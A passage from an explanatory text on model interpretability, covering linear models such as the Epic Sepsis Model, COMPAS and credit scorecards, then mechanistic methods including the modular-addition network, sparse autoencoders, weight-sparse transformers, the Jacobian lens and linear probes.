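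Curves can also reveal problems that a single weight would not show. The additive model's curve for heart rate looked strange, and the researchers found that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had entered normal rates as zero.

The asthma case shows that people can find a dangerous pattern by reading a model, but not how often they do. To estimate that, researchers would need to review many models, count the dangerous patterns in each and record how many the readers found. People retell this case because the doctors caught the error, but misleading weights that nobody notices usually go unreported.

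### Linear models that outsiders cannot inspect

A model can also be opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated to understand from those that are proprietary. People at least know which features a complicated public model uses and can analyse its parts, but they may not even be able to try different inputs on a simple model that is kept secret.

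The Epic Sepsis Model is a linear model whose details are secret. It is meant to warn hospital staff early about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells medical records software, built it from about 405,000 patient encounters. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it is a penalized logistic regression, and researchers worried about how little outsiders could learn about it.

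*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, meaning it scored a stay with sepsis higher than one without it only 63% of the time. This was substantially worse than Epic had reported.

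According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong. So part of the disagreement was about what the model should predict, and looking at the weights could not have settled that.

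The secrecy did not prevent the test either, because calculating an AUC takes only a model's scores and the patients' outcomes. But the secrecy left hospitals with fewer ways to find problems in advance. Suppose a sepsis model gave a large weight to whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Anyone who saw this weight would suspect that the warnings came too late. With the weights hidden, the hospital would have to collect data on thousands of patients to find out.

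The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports later research in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, so the figure of 0.63 is not a general measure of its accuracy. An editorial on the original study, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, urged hospitals to employ people who can test such models locally. It warned that more complex models might be impossible to test this way, which would leave developers with more responsibility to publish the models' features and results.

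When a model is secret, outsiders may also study a substitute model and draw the wrong conclusion. American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary score, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found a weight on race and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history. If the score falls steeply with age among young people and then levels off, a straight line fits this relationship badly, and the linear model can reduce its error by putting weight on race, which is correlated with age.

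She adds that COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. But it has more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their data. With a published formula, a defendant could at least recalculate the score.

Anyone who can choose the inputs freely and see the exact score can recover every weight in a linear model with ten features using 11 well-chosen queries. Rudin points out that this gives companies an incentive to make a secret model more complicated than it needs to be.

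### Reasons for refusing credit

A credit scorecard is a linear model that gives an applicant points for each feature. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* reports that FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. The models' features are ranges of quantities such as the average age of a person's accounts, debt ratio and number of late payments.

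To turn logistic regression weights into points, a lender can multiply them by a constant. If 20 points are to double the odds of repayment, a weight of 0.69 becomes 20 points. Suppose a lender requires 80 points and an applicant has 50 (all of these numbers are invented):

| Feature | Applicant's points | Best possible | Average applicant | Below best | Below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio above 60% | 10 | 50 | 25 | 40 | 15 |
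| Accounts less than two years old on average | 10 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 25 |
| One late payment | 30 | 55 | 50 | 25 | 20 |

If the lender gives the two features on which the applicant falls furthest below the best possible score, the reasons are debt and new accounts. If it compares the applicant with the average instead, the reasons are new accounts and the late payment. Both lists are correct for the same model and decision, but the second omits debt, which is the main reason in the first.

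The choice of reference category doesn't affect these gaps if the lender fits the model without a penalty, but the boundaries of the ranges do. If the next range runs from 30% to 60% and earns 30 points, the applicant gains 20 points by reducing the debt ratio from 61% to 59%, but nothing by reducing it from 95% to 61%.

The reasons also depend on how many features describe the same thing. In Caruana and colleagues' model of hospital readmission, the four largest contributions for one patient came from the number of hospital stays in total and in the last 12, six and three months. A stay in the last three months counts in all four. If a lender split late payments into overlapping counts like these, the counts might fill the whole list of reasons, or each might contribute too little to appear on it.

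Rudin describes a kind of model whose decisions have more definite reasons. It refuses a loan if an applicant meets any one of several conditions, such as having at least four bad debts. Even if the model has hundreds of conditions, any one that applies is a complete reason for the refusal. On a scorecard, a low score on one feature is a complete reason only if it rules out a pass whatever the other scores are. In this example, someone with the applicant's debt ratio could still reach 105 points.

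An applicant may care more about what to do next. Reducing the debt ratio to the best range would raise the total to 90, and having much older accounts would raise it to 80, so either would be enough. Removing the late payment would raise it only to 75. These calculations are easy with the scorecard, but it doesn't show which change is easier for the applicant. Rudin notes that lenders would need to know how difficult each change would be for a particular person, which is hard to find out.

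A change may also improve a person's score without making them more likely to repay. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that borrowers can lower their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. Rudin replies that if people can game a score, it was probably badly designed, and that a better credit score should mean better creditworthiness. This is a reasonable goal, but the weights don't show whether lenders have met it. To find out, lenders would have to follow borrowers whose limits rose and see whether they repaid more often than similar borrowers whose limits stayed the same.

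## How far deep networks can be simulated and decomposed

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hold that no multilayer network is simulatable or decomposable, whatever its size. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, have since found partial exceptions. The most complete exception is a small network that adds numbers.

### A network that adds by rotation

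Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and subtract 113 if the sum exceeded 112, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was a transformer, the type behind most language models, with one layer and roughly 226,000 weights. An attention step combined information about the two numbers, and 512 hidden units then processed the result.

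The network received each number as a symbol, not a quantity, and training had to find 128 values to represent it. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the others, so it had only memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

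To find out what had changed, Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and saw regular waves. They concluded that the network turns numbers into angles, which wrap around after a full turn just as the sums wrap around after 112. It does this in four steps:

1. It places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network represents this angle by cos(wa) and sin(wa). It uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
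2. It combines the two numbers a and b by using rules from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c, it computes:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

4. It adds up these values for the five frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

The cosine in the third step reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. One frequency would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers come very close to 1. Three of the five frequencies show how the others help:

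| Distance from the right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | −0.42 | −0.41 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | −0.65 | 1.30 |

For each possible answer c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the last two steps are weighted sums. The network therefore ends in a linear model, and its earlier parts compute that model's features.

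Nanda and colleagues tested their account by changing the network. When they kept only the five frequencies in its output scores, its error on new pairs fell by 70%. When they removed the parts of the hidden activity that carry those frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing. These tests are much stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of the weights, because a wrong account would probably have failed them.

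### What a person can follow in this network

Someone who knows the algorithm can predict the network's answers by ordinary addition, without calculating any cosines. This does not count as simulation in Lipton's sense, which requires working through the actual weights and would take about five days at one operation per second. The algorithm also simplifies the network slightly, accounting for 95% of the variation in its output scores.

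The network is also only partly decomposable. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula with a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activity. Each of these units has a mathematical meaning, such as "a wave with frequency 14". The other 79 fit such a formula less well. Nanda and colleagues replaced the activity of the 433 units with the formulas, which raised the error by only 3%.

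They also retrained the network from four other random starting points. Each time it learned the same algorithm for addition, but with three or four frequencies instead of five, and mostly different ones. One network used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

Later papers help explain these differences. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the learned features to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting weights give some features a head start. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews research in which other training settings led to qualitatively different circuits. For example, simpler networks without attention used every available frequency. The paper argues that all these circuits implement one abstract algorithm. If so, whether two networks "do the same thing"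 depends on how abstractly we describe them.

Nanda and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. It took a lot of manual effort, and the network had only one task, with known answers. A language model performs a very large number of tasks, and for many of them nobody can write down a correct algorithm to look for inside it.

### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

In large language models, a single unit typically responds to several unrelated things, so it has no simple label. A common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so it can't reserve a unit for each (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Researchers call this superposition.

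Suppose two units have to represent three concepts, and their activity can be negative. The network can give each concept its own combination of values, or direction (the numbers and concepts are invented):

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Rhymes | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Court citations | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 now responds to all three concepts and unit 2 to two of them. If unit 1 is −1 and unit 2 is 1.74, we can't identify the concept from either number alone, but the pair is exactly twice the direction for rhymes.

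A sparse autoencoder tries to learn such directions from the network's activity alone. It is a second, smaller model with two parts. The encoder turns the activity x into the strengths of a large number of components, and the decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the activity:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here fᵢ is the strength of component i and dᵢ is its direction. The encoder's weights are eᵢ, and eᵢ · x means multiplying each by the matching value in x and adding up the results. The constants are bᵢ and c. There are usually many more components than units. Training makes this quantity as small as possible across many pieces of text:

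‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activity. The second is a lasso penalty on the components' strengths rather than on weights, and it makes most strengths zero for any one piece of text. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest components.

In the example, suppose the encoder uses the three directions as weights, with no constants. The activity (−1, 1.74) then gives −1 for Texas, 2 for rhymes and −1 for court citations. The cut-off turns these into 0, 2 and 0, which rebuild the activity exactly.

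Strengths of 1, 3 and 1 would rebuild it equally well, because the three directions add up to zero. The clinic that recorded the same blood pressure in two units had a similar problem. Here the first set of strengths is the better solution because its penalty is 2λ, compared with 5λ for the second.

The method works less well when concepts occur together. If Texas and rhymes are both present with a strength of 1, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the same encoder gives each only half its strength. Superposition is therefore most practical for concepts that rarely occur together.

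People, or more often a language model, label each component of a sparse autoencoder by looking at the texts in which it is active. The label is a post-hoc description and may be incomplete or wrong.

### Tracing the steps behind an answer

To follow a calculation, a person needs to know both what the components mean and how they affect one another. Lindsey and colleagues studied these effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a network similar to a sparse autoencoder, with 30 million components, to stand in for the model's hidden units. For each prompt, they then graphed the components that contributed most to the output and their effects on one another.

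One prompt was an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, a group of components for Dallas activated a group for Texas, which raised the score for "Austin" together with components for capitals. The graph also had a direct path from the Dallas group to "Austin", so the model combined the two steps with a shortcut.

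The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas components, the Texas components weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas components and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the Texas step to produce its answer.

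But such clear results are not typical. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, although they say this is hard to quantify. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In only about half of the poems, for instance, did they find components for a rhyming word that were active before its line began. In the others, the method may have missed these components, or the model may not have chosen the word in advance.

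The graphs also leave parts of the calculation unexplained. The replacement does not reproduce the original activity perfectly, so each graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. The replacement also takes the attention patterns as given. Researchers then remove minor components and group the rest by hand. The breakdown of a linear prediction has no such gaps. However, a Texas component has a recognizable meaning that no single unit or raw weight in the model is likely to have.

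### Whether the same components come back

If the components were the network's real parts, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model, by training two autoencoders with about 32,000 components each on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. An algorithm then paired each component in one with its closest counterpart in the other. A pair counted as shared if both the encoder weights and the directions had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means they point the same way.

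By this standard, only 42% of the components were shared. The figure was 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 components trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the smaller model, about 35% of the components in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Shared components had better labels on average, but many unshared ones also had good labels, so the unshared ones are not just noise. One unshared component was active on abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second autoencoder might have concluded that the network has no component for these citations.

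Overlap rose with longer training and fell with more components. Autoencoders with the lasso penalty overlapped more than those that keep a fixed number of components. Earlier studies of small autoencoders with this penalty had found overlaps above 90%. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the components are a useful way to divide up the activity, but not a complete list of the features the network uses.

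The same researchers also reach different conclusions about which components are easiest to interpret. Usually, one language model labels a component and another uses the label to predict where the component is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 components of two language models this way and repeated the scoring under different conditions. One score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

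The ten best-explained components on the Pile were mostly different from those on C4, though both are collections of general text. Two random lists would share about 0.4 components on average, and by the correlation score, the actual overlap was only 0.68 times that. The average score changed much less, so reporting only averages would hide how much the top components differed.

The ranking seems to be unstable largely because it depends on which examples happen to be in the test. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same collection, three of their four scores gave top-ten lists that overlapped about as much as they would by chance, or less. Rewording the labels had much less effect on most scores. A ranking can also change for good reasons, since a component that responds to program code may matter little in encyclopedia articles, but the researchers argue that this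 can't explain the difference between two collections as similar as the Pile and C4.

### How this differs from unstable linear weights

These results resemble the lasso's unstable choice among near-duplicate features, which often left body weight out of models of body fat. A part missing from either list may still matter.

The analogy fails in several ways. Least-squares weights normally change only when the data change, and more data makes them steadier. The two autoencoders were trained on identical data but differ because their training objective, like that of most networks, has many local minima, and the random start determines which one training reaches. Paulo and Belrose also found that larger autoencoders agreed less with each other.

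Another difference is that refitting a linear model produces a new model, which may make different predictions, while retraining a sparse autoencoder leaves the language model under study unchanged. Disagreement between retrained autoencoders therefore shows that the method has not found a unique way to divide the language model into parts, not that the language model is unstable.

The problem is also easier to notice in a linear model. After refitting, the weight on mean atomic mass still belongs to the same feature, so anyone can see that the weight's sign has changed. The components of a decomposed network have no names or fixed order, so researchers need an algorithm and a threshold to decide whether two of them are the same.

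### Training networks that are easier to take apart

Researchers can train a network with fewer connections instead of interpreting an ordinary network through a second model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

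They then gave each model 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part stayed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

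The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. Early in the network, one node detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention step uses the first node to find the opening mark and copies the second node's value, which determines the closing mark. The circuit has fewer connections than any network that participants simulated by hand in the experiments by Slack and colleagues, although an attention step is harder to work through than a sum.

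Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a list within a list. Gao and colleagues realized that this method should fail for long lists. To use made-up numbers, two opening brackets among 100 symbols give an average of 0.02, which is lower than the 0.05 from one bracket among 20. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Understanding the circuit revealed this weakness in advance, much as the weight of $350,000 per bathroom revealed which apartments a linear model would overprice.

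It would be harder to find such circuits without knowing what to look for, because their parts also connect to the rest of the network:

| Task | Connections of the parts described | Could researchers trace it without examples of the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Close a quotation | 41, of which the circuit uses nine | Probably |
| Close a list | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the description | Probably not |
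| Recall a variable's type | 100 | Perhaps not |

The answers in the last column are Gao and colleagues' judgements. They chose these three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Some of the nodes also respond to things outside the task.

The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both in training and in use. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect the method to produce models that compete with the best ordinary ones.

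Researchers have trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two at each layer. When they changed the node in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, and the researchers describe these results as preliminary.

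### Testing one weight at a time

Decomposability requires every weight to have a meaning, and small circuits do not show this. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested weights one by one, setting each to zero and recording where in a text the model's predictions changed. For each weight, a language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark", and the researchers kept the best one.

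A good rule covers most of a weight's effect and little else. Suppose that removing a weight raises the model's error by 10 units. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies removes 9 of those units, and restoring it only everywhere else removes 1, the rule scores 0.9. To pass, a rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to at most half of the text. Without the limit on text, "always" would be a perfect rule for any weight.

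| Model | Pass on the text used to write the rule | Pass on one new piece of text | Pass reliably on ten new pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia 70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are percentages of non-zero weights in a sample. Sparse training clearly helps, and the two models trained on stories are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. But about 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model had no rule that reliably passed. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with a large effect on predictions had a rule that passed.

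We can't compare these figures directly with a linear model, because the test rejects rules that apply more than half the time. It would reject the weight on bathrooms, which matters for every apartment, even though people can state exactly what that weight does to the price. A weight in the spam filter would pass easily, because it matters only when its word occurs in the message.

The rules are also limited because they describe only when a weight matters, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out. In a linear model, the weight also shows how much the prediction changes, and in which direction, when the input changes. A transformer weight can pass the test even if its effect on the output remains unexplained.

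### Reading networks with linear models

Some methods interpret a network by fitting or deriving a linear model of its internal activity. One is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic announced in July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*, alongside the paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It finds words that the activity in the middle of a language model makes more likely to appear in the output, either immediately or later.

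To build the lens, researchers measure how a small change in a layer's activity would change the activity in the final layer, then average the results over 1,000 prompts to get a table of weights, J. They multiply the layer's activity, h, by J and apply the model's own final step, which turns activity into a score for every word or part of a word. The lens replaces the remaining layers with one linear calculation.

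In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five while introspecting. The highest-scoring words in the middle layers included "halfway" and "done", although neither was in the prompt or the answer. Suppressing the activity that the lens picks out left the model's writing fluent but impaired its more complex reasoning, so these words reflect activity that the model uses to reason.

The lens still describes only part of the network. It gives mostly meaningless words in roughly the first third of the layers, covers only concepts that fit into a single unit of the model's vocabulary, and can't describe most of the model's features. There are also more words than dimensions in the activity, so many different combinations of words correspond to the same activity. The researchers get around this by allowing only a few words at a time, a limit they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

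An average can also hide effects that differ between cases. In the blood-pressure network, a higher left reading raises the prediction for some patients and lowers it by the same amount for others. If both kinds of patient are equally common, the average effect is zero, even though the network uses the left reading for everyone. The researchers average on purpose, to separate what the activity generally makes more likely from its role in one prompt, but the lens could therefore miss a concept whose effects cancel out.

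### Linear probes and concept vectors

A linear probe is a linear model that predicts a concept from a network's internal activity. To build one, researchers run many texts through the network, record the activity in one layer, label each text by whether it contains the concept, and fit a logistic regression. Its weights form a direction in the activity, called a concept vector.

Although a probe is a linear model, it isn't decomposable in Lipton's sense, because its features are anonymous units. An accurate probe shows that the network's activity contains information about a concept, but showing that the network uses this information requires an intervention like the ones on the Texas components.

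Suppressors can also make a probe's weights misleading. If two units behave like the two brain sensors, so that the second contains only noise, the best probe still has weights of 1 and −1. This matters when researchers add the weights to a network's activity as a concept vector to change its behaviour. Adding (1, −1) lowers the second unit's activity, although the concept doesn't affect that unit. Haufe's transformation gives (1, 0), which is how the activity changes with the concept.

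Frederik Pahde and colleagues have proposed replacing a probe's weights with concept vectors based on this kind of pattern. The replacement makes sense for adding a concept to a network, but the original weights are better for detecting one, since only they cancel the noise.

The problem also affects linear explanations of a network's individual predictions. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a source of noise, d:

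x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ − d

x₃ = d

The task is to tell whether the two signals have the same sign. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂, and answers yes if the result is positive. Suppose s₁ = 3, s₂ = 1 and d = 1, so that the features are 4, 0 and 1. Near this case, the result rises by 1 per unit of x₁, 3 per unit of x₂ and about 2 per unit of x₃. A linear explanation of this prediction would therefore rank the noise (x₃) above one of the two signals (x₁).

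Gjølbye and colleagues propose applying Haufe's transformation to the linear explanation, using training cases close to the one being explained. In this example, the weight of x₃ becomes zero. On artificial images with known signals, the method highlighted fewer irrelevant pixels than the alternatives tested, including LIME and SHAP. The method needs enough training cases near each prediction, which may be hard to find when there are many features.

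As in the linear case, the classifier needs x₃ to cancel the noise in the other two features, despite the zero.
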